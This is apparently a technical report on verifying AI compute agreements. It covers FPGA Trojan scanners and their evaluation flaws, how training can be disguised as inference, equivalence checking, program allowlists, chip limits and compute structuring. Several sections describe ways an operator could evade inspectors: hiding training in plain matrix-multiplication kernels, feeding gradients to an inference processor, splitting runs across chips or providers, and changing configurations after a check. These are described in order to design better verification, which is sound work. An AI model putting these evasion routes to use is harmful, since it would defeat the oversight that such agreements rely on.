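share of value j = number of bytes equal to j / total number of bytes

BLADEI adds measures such as the variance of the bytes and how often neighbouring bytes differ, bringing the total to 278 numbers. A neural network also reads a segment of 4,096 bytes, about 0.1% of an average file in BLADEI's collection. BLADEI combines both kinds of information to decide whether the file contains a hardware Trojan, a circuit that someone has planted in an otherwise useful design, for example to leak its data. A second classifier assigns the design to a family, such as cryptography.

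None of these tools can read an encrypted bitstream, which, as Alrahis and colleagues point out, looks like random data.

| Tool | What it reads | Test designs | Reported errors | Time per design |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KIT checker | Netlist recovered from the bitstream | 1 attack design | No error rates | About 2 minutes |
| FPGADefender (2021 version) | Recovered or uploaded netlist | 3, for speed only | No error rates | 40 to 90 seconds |
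| Image classifier | Picture of the bitstream | 95 benign, 80 malicious | 2.9% of attacks missed, 4.3% false alarms | Up to 10 minutes for the picture |
| MaliGNNoma | Uploaded netlist as a graph | 47 benign, 68 malicious | 1 attack missed, 1 false alarm | 0.05 seconds for the prediction |
| Meta-Scanner | Bitstream statistics and estimated power | 475 in three risk classes | 2.1% in the wrong class | 1.6 seconds |
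| BLADEI | Raw bytes of the bitstream | 1,383 | 7 attacks missed, F1 score of 0.91 | 16.4 seconds |

The times come from different machines. BLADEI ran on the modest processor of a small development board and spent about 15 of the 16.4 seconds extracting the byte statistics. Stahle-Smith and colleagues propose a circuit that would count the bytes as the file passes through, which they estimate would take about 46 milliseconds, but they have not yet built the complete system. Any of these delays would be tolerable for a cloud provider, since Nassar and colleagues needed 27 minutes on average just to place and route a single design.

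### How far to trust the scores

The F1 score in the last row combines precision, the share of alarms that are right, with recall, the share of attacks that the tool catches. Stahle-Smith and colleagues report 127 attacks caught and 7 missed, a recall of 95%. They don't state the number of false alarms, but their other figures allow an estimate. If these counts come from the 20% of files set aside for testing, that set held about 277 files, of which about 143 were benign. An F1 score of 0.91, averaged over both classes, then implies about 18 false alarms, or roughly one benign design in eight. That is a high rate for a tool meant to run every time a design is loaded.

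Even this result may be too favourable. Stahle-Smith and colleagues made the 1,383 bitstreams from only 23 benchmark designs, about 60 from each, by having the software place and route the same circuits in different ways. They describe the split into training and test data as "categorized" but do not say that they kept all versions of a design in the same set. Under a random split, every design would almost certainly have appeared in both sets. The classifier could then have done well by recognising the clean and infected versions of designs in its training data.

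One of the paper's comparisons fits this suspicion. A nearest-neighbour classifier, which labels a file according to the most similar files in the training data, reached an accuracy of 0.90, almost the same as BLADEI's 0.91. The small gap would be unsurprising if the training data contained dozens of near-relatives of each test file. The result isn't proof, because planted circuits might leave similar traces in unrelated designs. Training on 22 of the designs and testing on the remaining one, for each design in turn, would show which explanation is right.

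An earlier version of the method was tested on an even narrower range of designs. Stahle-Smith (2025), in *Real-time ML-based Defense Against Malicious Payload in Reconfigurable Embedded Systems*, reported an F1 score of 0.97 on 122 files from two kinds of design, an encryption module and a serial port. The later version scored lower on 23 designs, though the method had also changed.

The image classifier has a similar problem. Chaudhuri and Chakrabarty had 175 bitstreams and enlarged the collection to 314 images by flipping and rotating them. They don't make clear whether an image could be in the training data while its mirror image was in the test data. They also chose one setting of the network because it gave the best accuracy on the test data, so the reported 96.4% is probably somewhat too high.

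MaliGNNoma's accuracy of 98.24% comes from a cleaner procedure. Alrahis and colleagues tested the model on each of 115 netlists in turn, after training it on the others. It missed one oscillator and wrongly flagged one benign encryption circuit. They report a precision of 97.88%, but one false alarm and 67 correct ones give 98.5%. Other examples of the same attack stayed in the training data, so when the model judged one of the 21 oscillators made from multiplexers, it had usually trained on most of the other 20. The result shows that MaliGNNoma recognises further examples of attacks it knows, but it is little evidence of how well the model would detect new ones.

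Meta-Scanner's main result, an accuracy of 97.9%, has the same limitation, because its 475 designs are combinations and modifications of 26 basic ones and Nassar and colleagues split them at random. But they also ran the harder test, in which they removed every bitstream containing a particular basic design from the training data, retrained the classifier and tested it on the removed bitstreams. They did the same with whole categories of design. They say that none of the earlier learned scanners had been tested this way.

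For most categories, accuracy and the recall of high-risk designs stayed above 90%. For example, the classifier still recognised an attack based on one encryption algorithm after training on attacks based on others. Both figures were very low for attacks made only from memory blocks or only from latches (simple storage elements). These were the only attacks in the collection that used no lookup tables, so without them the classifier had no examples of dangerous designs of this kind to learn from. Nassar and colleagues recommend retraining the classifier whenever a new kind of attack becomes known, which takes about two minutes but does not help against the first attacker to use a method.

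The comparison with older tools deserves less weight than the 84.0% figure suggests. Nassar and colleagues did not run the older tools on their 475 designs. They counted every attack of a kind that a tool's developers claimed to detect as detected, and all others as missed. They call this conservative. It is generous about the claimed attacks, but a tool may also catch attacks that its developers never mentioned. MaliGNNoma scores 83.6% on Meta-Scanner's designs by this method. Alrahis and colleagues had compared MaliGNNoma with its predecessors in much the same way. Both comparisons depend heavily on which attacks the new tool's developers included in the collection.

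The labels in these two collections are unusually reliable, however, because both groups loaded their designs onto a real FPGA board and checked which ones crashed it or caused errors in neighbouring circuits. BLADEI's labels cover a different kind of harm, planted circuits that need not draw much power, so a good score on one kind is not evidence of protection against the other.

### False alarms when attacks are rare

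In all these collections, malicious designs make up a large share, 59% in MaliGNNoma's case. Among a provider's real customers they are presumably rare. Suppose a provider receives 10,000 designs, of which 10 are malicious, and uses a scanner that catches 98% of attacks and wrongly flags 2% of benign designs:

- correct alarms: 10 × 0.98 = 9.8
- false alarms: 9,990 × 0.02 ≈ 200
- share of alarms that are correct: 9.8 / 209.6 ≈ 4.7%

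So more than 95% of the alarms are false, even though the scanner is right about 98% of all designs. The rates in this example are close to those of MaliGNNoma, which detected 67 of 68 attacks (98.5%) and raised a false alarm on one of 47 benign designs (2.1%). The provider would get about 430 false alarms at the image classifier's false-alarm rate of 4.3%, and more than 1,200 at the rate estimated above for BLADEI.

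If the provider automatically refused every flagged design, it would turn away about 20 harmless designs for each attack. Having engineers review 200 designs out of 10,000 seems more reasonable. It helps them if the scanner gives a reason for flagging a design. FPGADefender can name the check that a design failed. MaliGNNoma highlights part of the design, which is less dependable. For 70% of the test designs, the highlighted part was enough to reproduce the model's original result. But in attacks based on encryption modules, the whole circuit contributes to the harm, so there may be no suspicious part to highlight.

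In the example, a design that passes the scan has about a 1 in 49,000 chance of being malicious, compared with 1 in 1,000 before screening. The scanner misses 0.2 attacks on average among the roughly 9,790 designs it accepts. These figures hold only as long as attackers use methods that the scanner can recognise, and a competent attacker has every reason to use others.

For half of the alarms to be correct, the false-alarm rate would have to fall to about 0.1%. Showing with 95% confidence that a scanner achieves this rate would require testing it on about 3,000 benign designs without a false alarm, and MaliGNNoma's developers had only 47. It is also unclear whether their benign examples resemble what customers load. Nassar and colleagues had no access to real customers' designs and found no benchmark for cloud FPGAs, so they relied mostly on public collections of test circuits, as other groups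 do. The false-alarm rate on commercial designs could be higher or lower than in any of these studies.

### From harmful circuits to declared workloads

An inspector checking an AI agreement would mostly be interested in designs that these scanners accept. MaliGNNoma's benign examples rightly include both a neural network and a Bitcoin miner, since neither harms the chip. Its developers trained the model to ignore the difference between these workloads, but claim 4, about the kind of workload, depends on that difference. Meta-Scanner's medium-risk class contains many large designs, because a large benign circuit can help a small attack crash the chip. But Meta-Scanner groups designs by the strain they put on the power supply, regardless of what they compute.

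BLADEI's second classifier, which sorts designs into seven families, comes closest to claim 4. Stahle-Smith and colleagues report near-perfect accuracy. Four of the family names indicate a function: cryptography, communications, processors, and buses and displays. The other three families, ITC99, ISCAS89 and ISCAS85, are named after published collections of test circuits, so a correct label identifies a circuit's collection but not its function. The seven families contain only 23 designs, and if the training data included versions of each, the classifier may have needed only to recognise individual designs.

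None of the seven families is for machine learning. A classifier of this type normally has to choose among the classes it was trained on, so it would probably put an AI accelerator into one of the seven. "Processor" might be a defensible answer but would be of little use to the inspector, because a processor's program is loaded after the bitstream.

Other experiments have made limited progress towards recognising functions. Chaudhuri and Chakrabarty mention an earlier neural network trained on partial bitstreams that contained components such as adders, subtractors and multipliers. Nassar and colleagues trained a separate recogniser for each of their basic designs, one of which was a neural network, but only to find out which of the five features mattered most. They don't report how reliably they could recognise neural networks.

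Finding multipliers and adders is not enough to identify a workload, because training and inference both consist largely of multiplications and additions, as do many audio and radio filters. To test whether a classifier could support claim 4, researchers would need training and inference circuits from many independent developers, and would have to exclude all of some developers' circuits from the classifier's training data. They would also need circuits designed to make one kind look like the other. None of the collections used to develop these scanners contains such circuits.

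## Judging what computation a known configuration permits

An inspector who has checked every hash on a GPU, or who has the complete netlist of an FPGA design and knows that the chip is running it, knows the full configuration. The inspector may still not know what the chip computes.

### One configuration, many workloads

A data-centre GPU can train a language model, serve it to customers or simulate the air flow around a wing with the same firmware and driver, because the kernels arrive only with the job. Settings narrow the possibilities a little. For example, a partition with 10 GB of memory cannot hold a model of 70 billion parameters at two bytes each, which takes 140 GB, but it can still either train or serve a smaller model.

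An FPGA's bitstream leaves the same gap if the circuit is a programmable processor. Microsoft's Project Brainwave is a well-documented example. *Serving DNNs in Real Time at Datacenter Scale with Project Brainwave* (Chung, Fowers and colleagues, 2018) describes how the system ran neural networks for the Bing search engine. Microsoft's engineers built one processor for neural networks and translated each network into instructions for it, rather than turning each network into its own circuit.

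*A Configurable Cloud-Scale DNN Processor for Real-Time AI* (Fowers, Ovtcharov and colleagues, 2018) lists the most common instructions, which read a vector, multiply it by a stored matrix, add another vector, apply a simple function to each number and write the result. A complete LSTM, a type of network then common in language processing, takes just under 100 lines. The operator switches to another network by loading new instructions and weights, without changing the bitstream.

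Designers like this approach because it saves time. According to *Reconfigurable Stream Network Architecture* (2024), users can compile a new operation for such a processor in seconds, whereas generating a new bitstream takes hours or days. *DLA* (2018), by Abdelfattah, Han and colleagues, presents a design that switches to another neural network in tens of clock cycles, which is less than a microsecond at usual FPGA speeds. Even a perfect reading of the bitstream therefore reveals little about which network the chip runs a moment later.

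The bitstream does limit how fast the chip can work. Fowers and colleagues give a formula for the unit that does nearly all of Brainwave's arithmetic:

operations per clock cycle = 2 × tile engines × dot-product engines per tile × lanes

An inspector with the netlist could count these parts. In the largest version that Fowers and colleagues tested, the unit can perform at most 2 × 6 × 400 × 40 = 192,000 operations per cycle, whatever instructions it runs, or 48 trillion per second at 250 MHz. At that rate, one chip would take about 6.6 years to perform 10^22 operations, the level at which the draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute starts to require approval. A thousand chips would take 2.4 days.

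The netlist also contains hints about the intended use. Microsoft adjusted the vector length, the number format and the numbers of lanes and tile engines to suit particular classes of neural network. The processor is clearly meant for inference, because it treats matrices as constants, which can enter only from the network or from external memory, and it multiplies numbers of very low precision. These features don't rule out training on a chip with this bitstream, as the arithmetic of training shows.

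### The arithmetic of one layer

A neural network consists of layers, and a simple layer is one matrix multiplication. Let X be a table with one row of numbers for each token (a word or part of a word), and let W be the layer's table of N weights. Inference computes

Y = XW

and passes Y on to the next layer.

Training starts in the same way. The program then compares the network's final output with the desired one and works backwards through the layers to find out how a small change in each number would affect the error. These rates of change are called gradients. If G is the gradient of Y, the layer needs two more products:

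gradient of X = GWᵀ

gradient of W = XᵀG

where ᵀ means that rows and columns change places. The preceding layer uses the gradient of X as its own G. The gradient of W shows how to change the weights:

new W = W − η × gradient of W

where η is a small number called the learning rate.

For example, if one token has X = (1, 2) and W has the rows (3, 1) and (0, 2), then Y = (3, 5). With G = (1, −1), the error would fall if the first output were lower and the second higher. The gradient of X is (2, −2), and the gradient of W has the rows (1, −1) and (2, −2). With η = 0.1, the new weights are (2.9, 1.1) and (−0.2, 2.2). The same input now gives (2.5, 5.5), so both outputs have moved in the right direction.

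| Product | Result | Operations per token | Inference | Training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| XW | Output of the layer | 2N | Yes | Yes |
| GWᵀ | Gradient of X | 2N | No | Yes |
| XᵀG | Gradient of W | 2N | No | Yes |

All three are ordinary matrix multiplications, as NVIDIA notes in its guide to such layers, so one kernel can compute them all. The same kernel can also perform the weight update. In another guide, NVIDIA defines the general operation as C = αAB + βC, where the result overwrites C. Setting A = Xᵀ, B = G, C = W, α = −η and β = 1 gives exactly the weight update above. Large training runs usually use more elaborate update rules that need extra kernels, but an operator trying to avoid detection could use this simpler one.

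A list of the kernels on a GPU may therefore look the same for training and inference. One multiplication routine in NVIDIA's software has an option that marks a call as part of a gradient computation. An inspector could use this option to detect training, but the program sets it, and a programmer who wanted to hide training could rearrange the data and call a plain multiplication instead.

The order of the operations distinguishes training from inference more clearly. An inference program runs through the layers in order, can discard each layer's input X after using it, and only reads the weights. A training program keeps every layer's X or recomputes it later. It then goes through the layers in reverse, computing two matrix products for each, and finally writes new weights. Writing new weights is the strongest sign of training, because inference doesn't require it.

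The inspector has to trace where the results of a computation go. A common way of adapting a finished model leaves its weights unchanged and trains small matrices added alongside them. Conversely, researchers sometimes compute gradients without training anything, for instance to see which words in a question influenced the answer.

The number of operations follows from the same three products. In each product, every weight is used in one multiplication and one addition per token, which gives about 2N operations per token for inference and 6N for training. EleutherAI's *transformer math* gives these estimates for whole language models, with N as the total number of parameters, and Farhadi and Pratt (2026) still teach the 6N figure in a university course. For a model with 70 billion parameters, this is 140 billion operations per token for inference and 420 billion for training.

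Ansari mentions that the H100 already contains counters for floating-point operations. An inspector could learn from their total how large a training run the chip could have completed, but not whether one took place, because inference on three tokens takes as many operations as training on one and would produce the same count.

Brainwave's restrictions now look weaker, because its main unit multiplies a stored matrix by incoming vectors and nothing requires that matrix to contain weights. An operator could send G over the network as though it were a weight matrix, then send the rows of Xᵀ as inputs, and the chip would return the gradient of W. An ordinary server could then update the weights and send them back for the next step. The published instructions appear to allow this, but it would be slow, because Brainwave gets its speed from loading a matrix once and using it many times. Its low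 precision would also be a problem. An inspector who knows the bitstream can conclude that Brainwave is a poor choice for training, but not that training on it is impossible.

### What the theory rules out

Rice's theorem, which the mathematician Henry Rice proved in 1953, shows that no tool can correctly report for every program whether it trains a model. The theorem concerns properties of the function that a program computes, that is, which outputs it gives for which inputs. If some programs have such a property and others don't, no procedure can correctly determine for every program whether it has the property.

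The proof is by contradiction. Suppose a procedure could always tell whether a program turns a dataset into the weights of a trained model. For any program P, we could write a new program that runs P, ignores its result, then trains a small network and returns the weights. The new program trains a model if and only if P stops, so the procedure would also reveal whether P stops. But Alan Turing showed in 1936 that no procedure can do this for all programs.

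The theorem applies to questions about the function a program computes. It does not cover whether a program performs more than 10^22 operations on a given input, because that depends on how the program runs. An inspector can always answer that question by running the program and counting operations until it stops or passes the limit, though this can take as much computation as the job itself. The theorem also assumes unlimited memory. A real chip has a finite number of states, so a procedure could in principle examine them all, but an H100 with 80 GB of memory has at least 2^640,000,000,000 states, too many to examine in practice.

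Circuits are finite as well, so a computer can in principle decide whether two of them always give the same outputs. If they have no internal memory, it can try every input. But 64 input bits allow 1.8 × 10^19 combinations, which would take 585 years to test at a billion per second. Better methods exist, but deciding whether two such circuits ever differ is NP-complete, which means that no known method stays reasonably fast on every large case. Most computer scientists doubt that one exists, and they believe the problem is harder still for circuits with internal memory, where it is PSPACE-complete.

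Neither result prevents an inspector from checking a particular design against a declared one, because both concern methods that must handle every possible case. Two versions of the same design usually share much of their structure, so a tool can match the registers (storage elements) of one with those of the other and then compare the small pieces of logic between registers. An inspector may also answer "not proven" and refuse the design, whereas Rice's theorem applies only to procedures that must always give a correct yes or no. If the rules require operators to submit designs that the inspector's tools can check, operators have a reason to keep their designs simple. The drawback is that the inspector will refuse some harmless designs.

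### Comparing a circuit with its declared design

Cahill, Hutchings and Goeders tried several such comparisons in *Approaches for FPGA Design Assurance* (2021), assuming that a designer trusts the source but not the commercial software that turns it into a bitstream.

| What they compared | Chip family | Extra logic needed | Unaltered designs that matched |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact placement and wiring of one module | Xilinx 7-series | 4.7% | All, after workarounds |
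| Logic of one module | Xilinx 7-series | 2.8% | All, after workarounds |
| Whole bitstream with the source | Lattice iCE40 | None | 12% |
| Whole bitstream with a netlist made from the source | Lattice iCE40 | 15 to 17% | All |

The single-module tests covered 53 modules, from simple counters to processors. The Xilinx software sometimes swapped the inputs of lookup tables at the edge of a module it was supposed to leave unchanged, so Cahill and colleagues had to lock these inputs in place. Both tests also relied on that software to report the finished circuit accurately. A checker has to start from the bitstream itself to detect later changes to it.

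Cahill and colleagues therefore converted bitstreams for small Lattice chips back into netlists and compared these with the source. Only 12% matched, although nobody had tampered with them. The commercial software rearranges a circuit to make it smaller or faster, and the checker often could not match the result to the source. In an early trial, even a counter that blinked a light failed because the software had removed one storage element. A mismatch in this kind of test is therefore not evidence of wrongdoing.

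The later success came from changing how the designs were built. Cahill and colleagues used Yosys, an open-source program, to turn the source into a netlist, then passed the netlist to the commercial software. They also switched to a checker made for FPGAs. The resulting bitstreams matched the Yosys netlists for all 17 designs. This proves less than a match with the source would, because an inspector still has to trust Yosys or examine its output. But anyone can read Yosys's code, unlike that of the commercial software.

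Cahill and colleagues also made 20 altered versions of each design, for example by crossing two wires or connecting an internal signal to an extra output. The checker detected every change that affected what the circuit did. Because it considers all possible inputs, it should also find a planted circuit that activates only on one rare input. Ordinary testing would almost certainly miss such a circuit.

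The comparison took between 3 seconds and about 5 minutes for unaltered designs. For altered designs, the average time was as long as 5 hours, and a few comparisons had not finished after more than a week. An inspector would need to set a time limit and treat a design as unproven if its comparison exceeds that limit.

Size is a greater obstacle. The largest of the 17 designs used about 4,000 lookup tables. The largest Brainwave processor uses 845,719 of Intel's logic units, more than 200 times as many, and each unit is larger than a Lattice lookup table. Cahill and colleagues say that scaling up such comparisons will require new methods. Tools for converting a bitstream to a netlist also exist for only some chip families, though a provider can avoid this step if it receives a netlist and generates the bitstream itself, as AWS did. Even if an inspector proved that a chip contains exactly the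 declared Brainwave processor, they would still not have the instructions it runs.

### Rebuilding from source

An inspector can often avoid analysing the circuit by rebuilding the file from its declared source and comparing hashes, as with a virtual machine's image. This requires a reproducible build, one that gives an identical file every time.

For an FPGA, the operator has to supply the exact version of the design software and every setting, including the seed, which is the starting number for the many arbitrary choices the software makes when it places and connects the components. The check then requires one additional build and a licence for the commercial software. The build can take hours or days for a large design, but the time does not become unmanageable, as it can with equivalence checking.

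If someone has planted a backdoor in the design software and both sides use the same copy, both builds will contain the backdoor and the hashes will match, so rebuilding won't reveal it. Equivalence checking could expose it by using a separate checker to compare the finished circuit with the source. It would make sense to use both rebuilding and equivalence checking for a small but critical part of a design, such as the logic that controls what may leave the chip.

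GPU programs pose a different problem because the software compiles some kernels during the job, so the inspector has no finished file to compare in advance. An operator could compile everything beforehand and allow the machine to load only those files. This would be less convenient and perhaps slower, but it would give the inspector a fixed set of programs to rebuild.

### Approving programs in advance

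Once inspectors have reviewed a program, they can put its hash on a list and require the machine to run only listed programs. Scher and Thiergart suggest a similar approach for testing AI models, in which confidential computing could ensure that only code approved by both sides runs, without giving either side access to the other's sensitive data. They caution that existing AI chips may not be secure enough against a well-resourced state.

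How much such a list proves depends on how narrow the programs are. Approving the Python language or PyTorch, a widely used AI library, rules out almost no computation, because both run whatever script the user supplies. Even a small program that only computes Y = XW is too general if the user can choose both matrices. The user could enter Xᵀ in place of X and G in place of W and receive the gradient of W, as with Brainwave.

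The list should therefore fix the weights along with the program, by including the hash of the weights file. A looser rule would let operators change the weights, but only, for example, once a day. Serving a model rarely requires changing them more often. Training through the loophole would need new matrices at every step, and a training run usually takes thousands of steps.

The list needs continual updating. According to Chung and colleagues, Bing tried new models in production every day, and Microsoft released modified FPGA designs every few days to weeks. If each review took a month, the list would always be out of date. Inspectors could save time by reviewing only the changes since the last approved version, but they would have to check that a series of harmless-looking changes did not add up to a training program.

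### Restricting the chip itself

A chip that could only perform inference would spare inspectors much of this work. Scher and Thiergart include inference-only chips among the technologies whose development has to start early. The Brainwave example suggests that leaving out instructions for training would not be enough, because matrix multiplication can perform most of the computation in training. The chip would also have to restrict how often anyone can load new weights, or store them in memory that nobody can rewrite. Permanent weights would make a chip useless once its model was out of date. The restriction also has to be built into the silicon, since the owner of an FPGA can remove it by loading another bitstream. New chips would also leave the millions of unrestricted ones already in use as they are.

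Scher and Thiergart consider limits on the connections between chips especially promising. In their example, 128 chips have fast connections to one another but only a very slow one to the outside. The slow connection can carry the text going in and out, but not the gradients that chips must exchange in a larger training run. They think such limits are feasible with minor changes to existing technology and without access to code.

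A link of 1 megabyte per second can carry about 250,000 tokens per second at 4 bytes each. The same link would take about 39 hours to send the gradients of a model with 70 billion parameters once, since they amount to 140 gigabytes at 2 bytes each. Training methods that compress the gradients or exchange them less often would reduce this difference, and Scher and Thiergart name progress in distributed training as one of the main difficulties for verification in general.

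The limit also does not prevent training within a group. At the draft treaty's estimate of the speed per chip, 128 H100s would reach 10^22 operations in less than a day and the prohibited level of 10^24 in about three months. Limiting groups to this size would prevent the largest training runs but not all the runs that the draft treaty regulates.

Another approach is to limit how much computation a chip does, whatever its purpose. Ansari describes a proposal to spread thousands of small security blocks across a chip, each counting down a licensed allowance. Ten thousand blocks would take up less than 1% of an H100's area. No working prototype exists, and Ansari cites an estimate of 18 months to 4 years for development and another 4 years for the chips to spread widely enough.

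Such an allowance would restrict inference as much as training. With 10^22 operations, an operator could serve about 71 billion tokens from a model with 70 billion parameters before needing a new licence. A busy service would have to keep getting new licences, and the issuer would again want to know what the operator was using them for.

### Inspectors who read the code

Most of these methods need years of development before they could support an international agreement. Scher and Thiergart argue that greater access can often make up for immature technology. For example, an inspector who is allowed to read the operator's source code does not need a tool that recognises training automatically.

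Training code usually has a recognisable structure. In PyTorch, for example, it normally calls "backward" to compute the gradients and "step" to update the weights. A dishonest programmer could avoid both names, but the inspector would still find a large amount of matrix arithmetic whose results end up in a file of weights, and could ask what it was for. Rice's theorem is no obstacle here, because the inspector can reject any code that a person can't understand.

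Reading the source also complements equivalence checking and reproducible builds. These automatic methods connect the file on the machine to its source, but someone still has to judge whether the source does what the operator claims. Reading alone is not enough, because an operator could show the inspectors one program and run another. The inspectors also need a hash of what the machine loaded, or they have to supervise the loading themselves.

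The main drawback is that source code can reveal a company's training methods or a government's military applications to inspectors who may come from a rival state. Scher and Thiergart propose temporary access, which limits the exposure but requires inspectors to return when the code changes. They also discuss rerunning parts of the declared work in a data centre that both sides trust not to leak it, but call this "a tall order". Their confidence that access can replace technology depends on governments being willing to grant it, and they assume strong political support from the start.

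## Payloads that are split or hidden

Screening a design, comparing hashes and proving equivalence each cover one file at one moment. An evader can put the harmful part elsewhere, for instance in a second file that another tenant loads, in data that arrives later, or in a change made after the check.

### Parts that do harm only together

Suppose two tenants share an FPGA, and each loads a circuit that draws a lot of power, but not enough to disturb the chip on its own. Both designs pass because the scanner examines them one at a time. But the circuits share a power supply, and together they may overload it.

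Nassar and colleagues confirmed this on their board. Two weakened attacks, neither of which could crash the chip alone, crashed it when they ran side by side. In another test, the attacker controlled only one circuit, which was also too weak alone, and a large harmless circuit next to it drew the rest of the power needed to crash the chip. A better scanner for single designs would not have helped, since nothing was wrong with the second circuit.

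Meta-Scanner therefore limits which designs can share a chip. It sorts designs into three risk classes, and the medium class covers those that could contribute to a crash in combination with another design, whether or not their owners intend harm. The provider puts at most one medium-risk design on each chip, alongside any number of low-risk ones.

The limit is one medium-risk tenant per chip because the defences are too slow to identify an attacker during an attack. Sensors on the chip can locate the region causing a voltage drop, but this takes ten microseconds or more, and some attacks succeed sooner. LoopBreaker, an earlier system from the same group, disconnects a tenant's internal wiring in a microsecond or two if the provider has already chosen the tenant. Choosing one during an attack takes hundreds of microseconds, which is too slow to stop almost any of the attacks that Nassar and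 colleagues tested. The provider can aim LoopBreaker in advance at a single medium-risk tenant, but with two it would have to guess which one to target.

The rule reduces capacity. Nassar and colleagues' collection contains 177 medium-risk designs and about as many low-risk ones. If real customers sent the same mix, each chip would hold one medium-risk design and, on average, one low-risk design. A chip with four regions would then be half empty on average, and the provider would need twice as many chips as without the rule.

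The rule also assumes that low-risk designs stay harmless in any combination. This is plausible for the layouts in the experiments, where each region took up 15% to 50% of the chip and only a few tenants could fit. A provider that divided its chips into smaller regions would have to test the assumption again.

### Matching the inspection to the harm

The two tenants escape notice because the provider inspects designs, while the harm depends on everything that shares a power supply. The same mismatch can occur at larger scales:

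| Harm | Unit of harm | What the inspector has to examine |
|---|---|---|
| One circuit overloads the power supply | Design | Its netlist or bitstream |
| Several circuits overload it together | Chip | All the designs on the chip |
| Many chips in one data centre carry out a forbidden training run | Cluster | The combined work of the connected chips |
| A developer divides the run among several providers | Customer | Records from all the providers, added up for each customer |

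In the third row, for example, 1,000 chips could split a run of 10^24 operations, the level that the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's draft treaty prohibits. Each chip would perform only 10^21 operations, a tenth of the amount at which the treaty's monitoring begins, so an inspector who judged the chips one by one would find nothing to report.

Inspecting only the larger unit can leave the cause of a problem unclear. A power reading for the whole chip can reveal an overload without identifying the tenant responsible, and a customer whose total exceeds a threshold may have run fifty unrelated experiments. Inspectors will often need to examine the smaller units to explain a problem they could only notice in the larger one.

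### Circuits that do harm only with certain inputs

Attack circuits made from slightly modified ordinary modules contain no loops for a scanner to find, and they strain the power supply only when their owner feeds them a particular pattern of data. The provider doesn't have that data when it checks the circuit, so a trial run with typical data may also look normal.

The provider therefore has to check whether any input could make the circuit dangerous. It can estimate the worst case, as FPGADefender does for one kind of wasteful switching. This is safe, but the provider would refuse some harmless circuits, because many have a worst case that their real data never produces.

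Learned classifiers are meant to avoid this by recognising the modifications. Two of the basic modules in Nassar and colleagues' collection appear in both benign and harmful versions, and Meta-Scanner correctly classified every design containing them. The test was fairly easy, because the training data included other examples of the same modifications.

Attackers can also surround a harmful circuit with ordinary ones, so that the whole design looks varied and useful. Nassar and colleagues used one group of standard test circuits as cover. When they left that group out of the training data, Meta-Scanner's overall accuracy stayed good, but it caught far fewer of the attacks, because it could recognise hidden attacks only after training on examples of them.

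A new kind of disguise may therefore work until somebody discovers it, so Alrahis and colleagues describe screening as only the first of several layers of defense. The others are restricting what the FPGA can reach elsewhere in the machine, separating tenants physically, and monitoring the chip during operation. Monitoring has the advantage of responding to the actual input, but it may respond too late to prevent a crash.

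Programmable processors such as Brainwave are an extreme case of the same problem, because their instructions arrive as data. Honest customers also use the processors this way, so an inspector looking for forbidden training can't treat it as a sign of bad intent.

### Changes after the check

An approval covers only the configuration the inspector examined. In *Silicon Heist* (USENIX Security 2026), Klix, Hahn and colleagues showed that a design could pass a commercial cloud's checks and then alter the chip's configuration. The provider has since fixed this weakness.

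The most direct defence is to refuse any design that can reconfigure the chip. Checking whether a design has this ability is simpler than judging whether it is harmful, because the provider does not have to predict how the customer would use it. Some honest customers want to swap parts of their circuit during a job. The provider can screen each new part and then make the swap for them.

Another defence is to repeat the measurement during operation. Each new measurement must cover what is on the chip at that moment, because a hash stored at loading time will not change if the contents are later altered. For an FPGA, the provider could read the configuration back from the chip and compare it with the approved one, ignoring the memory cells that change in normal use. The tenant must have no access to the component that does this, since an altered design could otherwise falsify the result.

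How often to measure depends on how long the alteration lasts. If it is present for a fraction f of the day and the inspector makes n checks at independent random times, then

chance of catching it = 1 − (1 − f)^n

With ten checks a day, the inspector has a 94% chance of catching an alteration that lasts six hours, but only about a 10% chance of catching one that lasts fifteen minutes. Catching the fifteen-minute alteration with 95% probability would take nearly 290 checks a day.

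Repeated measurement is more useful against a long computation, such as a training run, than against an attack on the power supply, which can be over in microseconds. For short attacks, the provider has to rely on refusing designs that can change the chip.

### Encrypted designs

Some tenants want to upload encrypted bitstreams to keep their designs secret from the provider. Providers don't allow this because they have to check the netlist first, and no scanner could read an encrypted design. Zeitouni, Vliegen and colleagues (2021) call this a paradox in *Trusted Configuration in Cloud FPGAs*.

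Hashes are of little help when the payload is encrypted. An inspector can use a hash to confirm that a chip received a particular encrypted file. But if the owner encrypts the same design with another key, its hash changes, and the inspector could not recognise it as one that had already passed inspection.

A trusted component could decrypt the design, scan it and sign the verdict without showing the design to the provider. Nassar and colleagues suggest that the scheme in *Trusted Configuration in Cloud FPGAs* could support Meta-Scanner in this way. The signed verdict would have to include a hash of the exact file. Otherwise, a customer could present a clean verdict on one design and load another.

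This arrangement is only as reliable as the scanner inside it. If the scanner passes an ordinary netlist by mistake, an engineer can still examine it later, but nobody can examine an encrypted design unless the owner hands over the key. The only safe choice for a provider without a trusted scanner is to refuse encrypted designs.

### Computations divided among providers

Bank customers sometimes split a large payment into several small ones to avoid the reports that banks must file on payments above a certain amount. This is called structuring, and researchers use the same term for the equivalent in AI compute.

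Suppose a law requires providers to report any job of 30 units of computation or more. A developer who needs 100 units rents 25 from each of four providers, so none of them has to report the job. But if all four send their records to a regulator, who adds them up by customer, the total is 100 and the evasion is obvious. This works only if the records include jobs well below the threshold, because none of this developer's jobs is reportable.

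Heim, Fist and colleagues (2024), in *Governing Through the Cloud*, consider such splitting relatively easy to detect within one provider, which can see all its data centres and customer records, and much harder to detect across several. They also point out that a well-placed threshold could force an evader to use more than ten providers. In the example, the threshold would have to fall from 30 units to 10. Each share would then have to be smaller than 10 units, so a 100-unit job would need at least eleven providers. The lower threshold would do less against smaller jobs, since a 15-unit job would still need only two providers. The regulator would also receive many more reports about harmless work.

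*Detecting Compute Structuring in AI Governance is Likely Feasible* (Seferis and Fist, 2026) contains the most detailed proposal for detecting split training runs. It considers two ways of dividing a run. In the sequential form, each job continues from the partly trained weights of the previous one. This is easier for the developer because the training itself hardly changes. In the parallel form, several accounts each train a copy of the model on different data and regularly exchange updates.

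The provider first flags any job that might be training. It flags a job if the number of operations, the operations per second or the speed of the connections between machines reaches the limit set for it. For a legal threshold of 10^26 operations, Seferis and Fist suggest flagging jobs of 10^24 or more, because many small jobs can add up to a large one.

The next step is to combine the flagged jobs of each customer:

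- Jobs that ran one after another count together.
- Jobs that ran at the same time count together if they exchanged more than a set amount of data.
- If the combined operations or the combined operations per second exceed a limit, an inspector takes a closer look.

In the example, the developer's four jobs would count together if they ran in sequence, or if they ran in parallel and exchanged enough data.

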